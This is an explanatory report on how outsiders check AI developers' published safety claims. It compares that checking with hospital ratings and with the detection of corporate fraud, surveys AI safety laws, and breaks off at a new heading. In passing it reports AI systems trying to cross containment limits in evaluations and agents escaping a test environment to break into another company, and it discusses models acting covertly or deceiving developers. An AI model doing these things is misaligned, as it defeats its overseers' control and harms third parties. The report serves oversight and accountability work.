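# Who Checks Published AI Safety Metrics, and What Motivates Them

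## What AI developers publish about safety, and what it means to check it

AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, publish a good deal about how safe those models are. A major release by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google normally comes with a system card (also called a model card or model report), in which the developer describes its tests of the model, the risks it sees and the safeguards it has added. Regulators, journalists, researchers and customers have little to rely on besides these documents, because the developer holds the model, the test logs and the records of what went wrong. An outside check is an attempt by someone other than the developer to find out whether a published claim is correct, or whether it supports the conclusion the developer draws from it.

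### What developers publish

A published indicator is any figure, rating or grade about a model's performance or safety that the public can read. The simplest kind is a benchmark score, usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes correctly. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, is a set of multi-step professional tasks in a command-line window. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on it and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57.9%, according to Anthropic's own figures in Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). Anthropic warned that small gaps between leading models no longer reliably reflect differences in real work.

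Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They are harder to run than benchmarks because a model that refuses to answer can look like one that doesn't know the answer. Testers therefore use tools, prompts and repeated attempts to bring out what the model can do, a process called elicitation. They often test a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during the test.

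Other indicators are ratings. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A threshold is the level of capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company also publishes risk reports under this policy, in which it argues for an overall rating covering all its models. In each system card, it explains how one new model changes that rating. Some of this publishing is voluntary, and some is now subject to laws in California and the European Union.

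Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short sheet to accompany a trained model, stating its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. By 2024 several formats were in use. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists data sheets, reward reports and system cards alongside model cards. The recipients in its own reporting proposal are governments, other developers and independent experts, and do not include the general public.

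The change from "model" to "system" is partly substantive. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. They are the same trained model with different safeguards, so a test result for one may not hold for the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is more than 210 pages long. Not every developer publishes that much. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews most large releases in a newsletter, under the name thezvi. His *Claude Opus 4.5* compares 150 pages from Anthropic with a brief overview from Google in late 2025, and his later *GPT 5.5* calls an OpenAI card "stingy" beside Anthropic's.

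### Three layers in one system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for that model mixes measured results, judgements about thresholds and a conclusion about overall risk. It helps to distinguish them, because a check that settles one may not help settle the others.

A measured result is the outcome of a test. For example, Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 in an evaluation of attempts to cross containment boundaries. To check this figure, someone has to run the test again with the same scenarios, the same harness and the same rule for what counts as an attempt. It also helps to know the underlying rates, which the article doesn't give, because a fall from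 20 attempts to 3 is an 85% reduction whether each count comes from a hundred runs or ten thousand.

The software used to run a test can affect a score more than the choice of model does. Before it tested Mythos 5.1, Anthropic updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and that seems right for the risk in question, since both models score far above the human expert average of 0.221. But an outsider who re-ran the test on a different version from the one Anthropic used would wrongly conclude that the published score was an error.

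The judgement that a model has or has not crossed a threshold is a different sort of claim. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities because it judges that the model differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and keeps several of the weaknesses that ruled out CB-2 for that model. Most of the evidence is therefore in the card for Mythos 5.1.

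That evidence is mixed. Anthropic asked specialists to try to get help with weapons from Mythos 5.1 and to score its usefulness from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median score was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. The company also reports weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. In a separate exercise, though, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' plans from the generalist teams' plans, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely made up for their lack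 of specialist expertise in this scenario.

That arguably does not come close to CB-2, since five teams are few and planning a crop defence is some distance from replacing one of a handful of world-leading weapons specialists. But a biosecurity researcher could accept every number and reach the opposite judgement. Re-running the test would not resolve this disagreement. It would take a second expert opinion on whether the evidence meets the definition, and possibly a debate about the definition itself, since Anthropic has revised its thresholds before.

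The highest-level claim is the conclusion about overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend) as "low" for Opus 5.5. Anthropic infers this rating from eight claims rather than measuring it with a test. The claims include that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that its analysis of the possible threats is sufficient. The same report raised the rating from "very low", which Anthropic attributes to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

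Checking a conclusion like this means reviewing an argument. A reviewer has to judge whether each of the eight claims is true, whether together they cover the ways things could go wrong, and whether "low" follows from them. Much of the evidence is internal (monitoring records, incident logs, details of training), and Anthropic redacts parts of the public version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed three earlier Anthropic risk reports in whole or part. METR's *Featured Research* lists these reviews separately from its tests of models.

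### Who ran the test

Developers do most of the testing behind their system cards. Anthropic, for example, states in the Mythos 5.1 card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. This is practical because only the developer has every version of the model and can test during training, but the developer also wants to release the product.

Contractors provide extra workers or rare expertise, but they work to the developer's brief. Anthropic uses crowd workers from outside platforms for some safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Among its specialist partners, SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop two long virology tasks, and Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied a design challenge that it had already given to 57 people. Such partners can make a test much better, but they do not by themselves make it an outside check, because the developer still decides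 which tests to commission and writes up the results. When the company under review also chooses and pays its reviewer, the arrangement is called "auditee pays".

An independent party sets its own questions and does not depend on the developer for its income. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. METR, a prominent example, takes no payment for this work but accepts free access and usage credits. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 over ten business days and used five tasks in its evaluation. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

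Independence comes in degrees, and money is only one part of it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations since March 2023 and marks twelve as partnerships with a developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all were of DeepSeek or Qwen models, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

An independent test can also cover less than the developer's document suggests. Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its researchers and has not doubled the pace of its AI development in a sustained way, and says external testing gave findings "consistent with this determination". METR states that it was collecting evidence about AI research ability, not verifying compliance with any particular threshold, and that it did not try to assess the model's alignment. The two statements are compatible, but Anthropic's does not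 mean that the card as a whole was independently confirmed. An audit would go further, because an auditor uses non-public information to review a developer's claims and practices against a standard.

### The steps of an outside check

A checker first has to find the relevant documents. For Opus 5.5, the rating is in the system card, the reasoning behind it is in a risk report from the previous month, much of the biological evidence is in another model's system card, and the rules are in the safety framework. Finding them all takes some time and a working knowledge of how they fit together, but no special access.

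Someone then has to read these documents. A 210-page card takes days to work through, and few people can judge virology, computer security and statistics equally well. Careful readers can find results that get little attention elsewhere. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) leads its safety claims with the best scores to date on the company's automated audit of behaviour. In the card, Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it compared, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production. Help Net Security's article on the launch mentions the 85% improvement but not the refusal result. Most coverage of the August risk report led with the misalignment rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its reporter also read the section on biological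 weapons and found a gap in the safeguards that had lasted eleven months.

The next step, testing whether the conclusion follows, requires expertise and patience but no access to the model. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's card, thezvi accepted that a model roughly as capable as one below a threshold should also count as below it. But he objected to the autonomy tests, which he called "fully saturated" because models already score so near the top that the results can no longer be used to distinguish a safe level from a dangerous one. He thought this left Anthropic relying on impressions. Scorecards, which are published and grade several developers on the same criteria, can also be produced from public documents alone.

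Access becomes decisive when someone tries to re-run a measurement. Anyone with an account can buy Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $20 per million of output, and can repeat a public benchmark if they can afford it. Ordinary access is not enough to repeat the dangerous-capability evaluations. Several of the biological scores in the Mythos 5.1 card come from an earlier helpful-only version, and an ordinary customer who tried the same tasks would run into refusals and filters. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. Even then, the result on METR's main test depended heavily on its own scoring choices, so a different result from a re-run does not automatically show that the developer's figure is wrong.

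Maier (2026) argues in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that nobody outside Anthropic can check the claims on the Opus 5.5 launch page. This is close to the truth for results from the company's internal tests, but too strong for public benchmarks.

A finding then has to reach people who can act on it. Independent writers can publish immediately, though their audience may be small. An evaluator with privileged access may reach more people but may need the developer to approve the text.

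The last step is a response. The developer may correct the document, change a safeguard or delay a release. A regulator or a customer may step in, or nothing may happen. Corrections are the easiest response to see. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, and withdrew its statement that it had trained only on the public training questions. The training data had also included the public test questions, although the reported scores came from a separate set that it had not trained on. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered one score by a tenth of a point and changed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", to match the wording of its original promise. The entries for these corrections do not record who noticed the errors, so it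 is unclear whether an outside reader prompted any of them.

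## Who reads the reports, and why few readers check them

The case for making developers publish safety documents depends on people outside the company reading them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that more transparency would help consumers, the public and future policymakers make better-informed decisions. It calls its approach "trust but verify". Verification requires someone to open the document, doubt a claim in it, and decide that the doubt is worth pursuing.

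### What the intended readers think of the documents

For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) asked 19 people who work on AI policy or advocacy to read this kind of document. Thirteen came from civil society organisations and six from law or regulation, and all but three were based in the United States. In hour-long sessions between July and October 2023, each participant listed the questions a perfect document would answer, then chose a real document and thought aloud while reading it. The choices included Google's Model Cards, Meta's System Cards and Microsoft's Transparency Notes, which explain how a Microsoft AI product works and where it falls short.

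Participants valued the documents, mostly as material for pressuring companies. Some said that American civil society works by raising "fire alarms", which means publicly shaming a company until it changes a practice. A few had also privately advised companies on models in development, though they suspected that companies mainly consulted them about the uncontroversial ones.

These readers found that the cards left out much of what they needed. An attorney who read Google's card for a face recognition model complained that it covered the model but not its uses, "which is where the harms happen". A researcher who read Meta's card for the Instagram feed noticed that it gave only some of the rules for selecting posts, and wanted the full list to work out which rule might hurt which group. Others wanted to know who had decided what problem the model should solve, what staff had to achieve to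 be promoted, and how much the company paid the people who labelled its data.

Participants also suspected that companies publish documents for their more presentable models but don't publish them for the models that most need outside attention. One reason they saw was that a company's lawyers may not want it to describe a harmful use in writing, since the description would show that the company knew about it.

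One attorney read the Transparency Note for a product that infers people's feelings from text. The attorney thought the limitations it listed were so serious that disclosing them was not enough while the company was still selling the product. The attorney accepted the note's facts but had no clear place to send an objection to its conclusion. Another participant said that transparency is the demand least likely to annoy anyone, and that it is often unclear what anyone does with the information once it is disclosed.

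The study is good evidence of what these readers want, but Kawakami and colleagues supplied the documents, so it doesn't show how often a regulator or campaigner opens one unprompted. All three researchers did the work at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part in research funded by a technology company. The researchers think their sample may therefore lean towards people sympathetic to the industry's efforts, which would make the complaints more striking. The documents were also much simpler than a 210-page system card that includes biological weapons tests. Download counts, citations in official papers or a survey of officials would measure readership more directly. Researchers have been collecting this sort of evidence for hospitals since the 1980s.

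### How patients and doctors use hospital ratings

By 2000, American patients had been able to look up hospitals' performance for more than a decade. In *The public release of performance data* (2000), Martin Marshall and colleagues reviewed research on the effects of publishing this information. They searched articles published between January 1986 and October 1999 and found mostly descriptive evaluations of only seven reporting systems. Patients and the employers who buy their health cover rarely looked for the information and did not understand or trust it. Most doctors were sceptical and did not use it, while hospitals responded to it the most.

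Readership could be small even when the stakes were high. Pennsylvania published a guide to death rates after heart bypass surgery. *Dying to Know* (Marshall, Shekelle and colleagues, 2000) describes a telephone survey of 474 patients who had undergone this operation in the previous year. Of the 60% who responded, 12% had known about the guide at the time of their surgery. Fewer than a quarter of that 12%, or under 3% of all respondents, said it had significantly affected their choice of surgeon. In another Pennsylvania survey, 87% of cardiologists said the guide had little or no influence on where they referred patients.

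Part of the problem was that patients did not know about the guide. When the interviewers described it, 56% of the patients said they would have liked to see it. But people also seem to respond more readily to a story than to a statistic. Marshall and colleagues discuss another study, in which federal figures on hospital deaths had almost no effect on how many patients a hospital treated. The number fell by about 9% after press reports of a single patient who died after falling off a trolley. They found the study's methods poorly described, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful.

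Some evidence points the other way. In New York, hospitals and surgeons with better bypass results gained market share faster after the state published its figures. But the effect faded with time, and the researchers made a positive result more likely by excluding patients in managed care, whose insurers restrict their choices.

Later research has not changed the picture much. Fung, Lim and colleagues (2008) updated the evidence in *Systematic Review*. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of a review of 45 studies, 11 suggested that publication led hospitals to work on quality. German hospitals have had to publish quality reports since 2005, but few members of the public know about them. *Perspective of potential patients on the hospital volume-outcome relationship*, an interview study, cites a Cochrane review which found that publishing quality information may make little or no difference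 to patients' long-term use of care. One likely reason is that patients trust their doctors to send them somewhere suitable.

### Readers' choices or the publisher's reputation

It is odd that hospitals respond to ratings that so few patients use. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which publication could improve care. Under selection, patients move to better providers, and under change, providers improve their own work, whether or not any patient has moved.

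An experiment in Wisconsin comes closest to separating them. In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers in Madison that buys health care jointly, published a report called *QualityCounts*. It rated 24 local hospitals as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected on deaths and complications. The Alliance put the report in the local newspaper, and some member employers posted it to their staff. For *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003), Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a confidential report on their own performance or no report. The researchers dropped seven hospitals for lack of data and surveyed the remaining 115 about nine months after publication.

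Hospitals in the public report were running an average of 3.4 out of seven possible activities to improve maternity care, compared with 2.5 for hospitals with a private report and 2.0 for those with none. The gap was much wider among hospitals with poor maternity scores. Many of these hospitals blamed their scores on haemorrhage after delivery, and 88% of those in the public report were working to reduce it, against 27% of those with a private report and 9% of those with none. The private-report hospitals knew just as much about their own failings, but the public couldn't see their results.

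Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, checked two years later whether the activity had helped. Of the eight hospitals in the public report that started with worse-than-expected maternity scores, only one still had such a score. In the private-report group, two-thirds of the 15 hospitals that started with poor scores still had them, and the proportion was almost as high among the 12 hospitals that received no report.

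The researchers examined 2,234 hospital stays from the year before publication and the year after, and found that patients had not shifted from low-rated to high-rated hospitals. About a quarter of a random sample of residents had come across the report in some form within two months. Among people who had come across it, only 4% had used it to choose or recommend a hospital by then, and 10% had done so within two years. But almost half of those who knew of the report had discussed it with someone over the two years, and they were better than other residents at naming the low-rated hospitals. The hospitals had told the researchers, correctly, that they expected the report to affect their public image and not their market share.

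Reputation looks like the more important route, at least in this case, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. The 24 hospitals in the public report were not chosen at random, and they may have responded because a major customer was behind the report. Most local doctors practised at only one hospital, so patients who wanted to switch hospitals usually had to switch doctors too, which would have discouraged switching regardless of the report. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted the two-year results for hospital size and other differences, the public and private groups had improved by about the same amount. The advantage of publication reappeared only after they removed one large hospital whose rating had fallen, and dropping an awkward case after seeing the results is a poor basis for a firm conclusion. The earlier difference in improvement activity doesn't depend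 on that step, but it comes from the hospitals' own accounts.

An organisation that worries about its reputation may also try to improve the figure rather than what it measures. In the Pennsylvania survey, nearly two-thirds of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on high-risk patients. Critics raised the same worry in New York, but an independent team found no reduction in such patients' access to surgery there. Some of the Wisconsin hospitals expected their scores to improve, and 15% of those asked how said the improvement would come only from changes in how they coded their records.

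The Alliance chose the measures for these ratings and took its data from a state agency. The hospitals had no control over the result, so they had a strong motive to look for mistakes in it. Hospitals in the public report rated the data as less valid than the other groups did, and those with the worst scores were the most critical. A developer, by contrast, writes its own system card. It has more reason to look for errors that make its model look dangerous than for errors that make it look safe, so the motive to look for flattering errors has to come mostly from outside the developer.

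### Information that fits a decision

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, gives a general account of when disclosure works and describes an "action cycle". An organisation publishes information, and users notice it, understand it and change a decision because of it. The organisation then notices the change in their behaviour and responds, ideally by improving. The cycle can break at any of these points. The book argues that disclosure works best when it fits into decisions users already make, so that it reaches them at the right moment and in a form they can use easily.

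A hygiene grade in a restaurant window reaches people as they are deciding where to eat. They need to read only one letter and can easily walk on to the next place, and the owner will notice the empty tables. The Pennsylvania bypass guide was much worse in almost all of these respects. Most patients did not know it existed when they needed it, and the doctors who might have consulted it for them already had settled referral habits.

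The action cycle also helps explain the frustration in the interviews about AI documents. A campaigner who finds a serious limitation in a model card can't cancel a purchase or withhold a licence herself, so she can at best persuade someone who can. The card comes out when the model is released, which may not be when a legislator or a member of the public has a decision to make. The cycle suggests that the most likely users are people whose jobs already include a decision the card could inform, such as an official judging whether a developer has kept to its own safety framework, or a company choosing which model to buy.

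The Wisconsin results complicate this account a little, since the hospitals acted without waiting for patients to leave. An organisation can respond to a reaction it only expects, but it needs some reason to expect one. Hibbard and colleagues thought publication would work elsewhere only if the report reached a wide public, readers could see at once which hospitals performed best and worst, and hospitals knew another report would follow within a year or two.

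None of this requires the reader to check anything. The diner relies on the inspector who awarded the grade, and the residents of Madison relied on the Alliance and on the firm that adjusted its figures for how ill each hospital's patients were. Many people seem content with this. *Citizen perspectives on the use of publicly reported primary care performance information* describes discussions with patients in three Canadian provinces. Many did not expect to look at the data themselves but were reassured that others would. A participant in British Columbia thought that providers "can't get away with anything if it's reported on", because the providers would not know who was reading.

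That attitude is sensible for any one person, as long as somebody reads the data. If everyone takes it, the provider can misreport quite a lot without being caught.

### Why worthwhile checks go undone

Suppose that someone is considering whether to check a claim in a system card. A simple condition describes when the check is worth this person's while:

p × G > C

Here p is the chance that a check finds an error others will accept as one, G is what the checker gains from finding it, and C is what the checker loses by doing the check. G can include money, a better job, public attention or the satisfaction of having made a model safer. C includes the time spent reading, the price of running the model and any damage to the checker's relations with the developer.

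Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a safety figure is wrong in a way she could demonstrate. Finding the error would be worth $100,000 to her in future income and reputation, but the check would cost $50,000. Checking would bring her $10,000 on average (0.1 × $100,000), which is $40,000 less than it would cost, so she does something else.

Now suppose that exposing the error would be worth $5 million to society, because customers and officials would otherwise rely on a safeguard that does not work. The check's expected value to society is 0.1 × $5 million, or $500,000, which is ten times its cost. The check is worth doing for society, but the researcher is still right, from her own point of view, not to do it.

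More generally, if V is the value to society of finding the error, a check is worth doing when p × V > C, but somebody will do it only when p × G > C. The worthwhile checks that go undone are therefore those where C / p is between G and V. In the example, C / p is $500,000, far above the researcher's gain of $100,000 and far below the $5 million value to society. She would have reason to do the check if her gain rose above $500,000, the cost fell below $10,000, or better information raised her chance of success above 50%. Smaller improvements in all three could also be enough. If her gain doubled to $200,000, the cost fell to $30,000 and the chance rose to 20%, she would expect to come out $10,000 ahead.

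The gap between G and V exists because a check is a public good: everyone can use a published finding, and one person's use leaves no less of it for others. Suppose the $5 million is spread evenly over 1,000 business customers, so each would gain $5,000 from knowing about the error. The check is then worth an expected $500 to each of them. No customer will pay $50,000 for that, although they would all come out well ahead if each contributed $50. Each would also prefer the others to pay. The same reasoning applies to journalists, campaigners and academics who would like to cite a careful review of a system card but would rather someone else spent the week on it.

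The chance p also depends on whether other people will agree that the claim is wrong, which is more likely for a benchmark score than for a judgement about a threshold. So the condition predicts that outsiders will concentrate on measured results, even when the judgement built on them matters more. It also predicts that outsiders will check developers with a good reputation too little, because their claims are more likely to be correct, which lowers p, and a review that only confirms a claim seldom gets much attention. Yet confirmation helps anyone who has to rely on the claim, and the possibility of a check may be what keeps the developer careful.

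The condition can also hold for people who check because they think it is important, such as METR's staff and the independent writers who review system cards. For them G is mostly not money, but they still need an income, and there are few of them compared with the number of claims.

### Who finds corporate fraud

Company accounts can be used to test this reasoning, because they are also figures that an organisation publishes about itself. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009 manuscript; revised version published in the *Journal of Finance*, 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and excluded smaller and foreign companies, cases that judges had dismissed and settlements below $3 million. That left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. Almost all such cases settle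 without an admission of guilt, so some may have involved negligence or honest mistakes.

For each case the researchers read about 800 news items to find out who first exposed the problem. This was not always the person who became famous for it. For example, they credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. In 64 of the 216 cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table covers the 152 cases that someone else exposed. Its figure for analysts was calculated by subtraction from the totals in Dyck and colleagues.

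| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Occasionally a very large reward; often the loss of a job |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | Trading profits |
| Financial analysts | about 14% | Lower risk of demotion, but no better chance of promotion |
| Regulators of the company's own industry | 13% | Not traced |
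| Journalists | 13% | Better chance of a better job |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Higher risk of losing the client |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator | 7% | Not traced |
| Law firms | 3% | Fees from lawsuits |
| Shareholders | 3% | Protection of their own investment |

Auditors and the SEC, who have a formal duty to catch fraud, together found fewer than a fifth of these cases. Shareholders had the most to lose as a group but found almost none. This fits the reasoning about public goods, since a shareholder who uncovers a fraud does all the work and shares the benefit with all the others.

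Dyck and colleagues then estimated how strongly money, career prospects and access to information affected who exposed a fraud. They considered ten types of possible detector for each fraud, so a type with no special advantage would have about a 10% chance of being the one to expose it. A financial incentive raised that chance by 23 percentage points and a career incentive raised it by 11.5, while lacking inside access lowered it by 15. In the condition above, the first two effects measure G and the last measures C.

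The clearest evidence on whether money motivates people to expose fraud comes from health care. Under the False Claims Act, a person who brings evidence that a company has defrauded the US government can receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Health care companies do much of their business with the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify for a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Employees who sued successfully under the Act received an average of $46.7 million.

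Most employees have no prospect of such a reward. They learn about a fraud through their work, with little or no extra effort, but reporting it can damage their careers. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name. Among those who were named, 82% said that their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they would not do it again. Dyck and colleagues note that these figures probably understate the risk of reporting, because they leave out employees who considered the likely consequences and kept quiet.

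Auditors are perhaps the most instructive comparison for AI evaluators. They have inside access and the expertise to use it, so finding a fraud should take them little effort. But half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, against 14% to 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light in some other way. The company made the decision in 91% of the splits that followed an auditor's disclosure. Dyck and colleagues found no significant evidence that these auditors won new clients to make up for the loss. If G is negative, a high p makes matters worse, because the auditor most likely to find something has the most reason not to look. The same danger exists wherever a developer chooses and pays its own reviewer.

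Journalists had the opposite incentive. Those who broke a fraud story were more likely than colleagues at the same publication to move to a better job. A scoop about a famous company is worth more, and journalists did favour the biggest cases. When Dyck and colleagues weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed, the journalists' share rose from 13% to 24%. With this weighting, the disadvantage of working without inside access also disappeared. Outsiders seem willing to investigate if the story is big enough. This leaves medium-sized problems at less famous companies to people with inside knowledge.

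The parallel with AI documents has limits. A fraud has a victim with a measurable loss, and share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around its exposure, which rewards a short seller directly. Discovering that a developer has overrated its safeguards may not produce anything comparable. Accounts also follow detailed rules, so it is easier to show that they are wrong than to show that a risk the developer called "low" is "moderate". Both differences suggest that outsiders have less reason to check system cards than accounts. The study also covers only frauds that somebody found, so it can show who tends to find them but not how many went undetected.

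Incentives to check can change quickly. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, a new auditing standard of October 2002 gave accountants more responsibility for detecting fraud. The share of frauds uncovered by auditors rose from 6% before the scandals to 24% after them, and the SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. The standard may not explain the whole increase, because the scandals had also destroyed the audit firm Arthur Andersen and frightened its rivals, and Congress had changed the law on auditing at about the same time. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which Congress introduced in the same period, had no detectable effect. This should worry anyone who relies on such protection for AI, which Bommasani and colleagues include among their main recommendations for California. Evidence from health care suggests that employees respond more strongly to rewards than to protection.

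## Regulators and legislators

Officials are the only readers of a system card who can order the company to hand over the records behind it. This power makes a check easier and more likely to succeed, but officials who have it may use it late or not at all. Although the SEC could demand records, it exposed few of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues traced.

### What four laws require

Four laws require the largest developers to report on safety to the public, officials or both: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text of SB 53. Law firms have summarised the RAISE Act, in Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), and SB 315, in National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.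 OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply with the AI Act.

| Law | What developers publish | What they send to officials | Who enforces it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Reports of serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety measures | Prompt reports of safety incidents | Attorney general | January 2027 |
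| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework; a report with each new model; redacted audit summaries | Full audit reports; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general | January 2027 for the ban on false statements; January 2028 for most other duties |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model report, where these help to assess or reduce risk | Safety framework; model reports; incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | Enforcement since August 2026 |

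SB 53 covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Its report on each new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of third-party evaluators. A system card that includes this information meets the requirement. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

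A large developer breaks this law if it fails to follow its own framework. It also breaks the law by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, so a researcher who finds a misleading claim in a system card can report it but can't sue over it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue and much less for the market leaders.

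Developers file their confidential reports with California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Large developers send it a summary of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. All developers covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The state's public records law does not apply to these documents, but from January 2027 the public will get an annual report with anonymised totals. Early in 2026 the office offered contact details but had not yet released its official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

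The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It covers a model deceiving its developer only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called this the most serious case of unexpected behaviour the company had seen. There were no reports of injuries, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to tell the Office of Emergency Services about it.

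SB 53 requires the office to review the incident reports it receives from developers, but doesn't require anyone to read the published frameworks and system cards. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind SB 53, had included third-party audits in an earlier bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill after the industry objected, and Wiener left the audits out of SB 53. He expects them to return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

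Illinois is the first state to require an independent auditor to check whether each large developer is following its framework. The audits will be annual, starting in 2028. The state will receive the full report, and the public will get a redacted summary. New York has no such requirement. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

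European fines can be much larger. A developer with inadequate safeguards can owe up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. The AI Office also sees much more than the public does, because the Code of Practice asks developers to send the office full model reports but to publish only summaries, and only in some cases.

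It is less clear which models the European law covers. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market, which would exclude most of the 2026 incidents because they happened during testing. A Commission official replied that the office will not apply the rules to testing as such, but they take effect once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico, which reports both views in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, expects the disagreement to end up in court.

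### What has prompted officials to act

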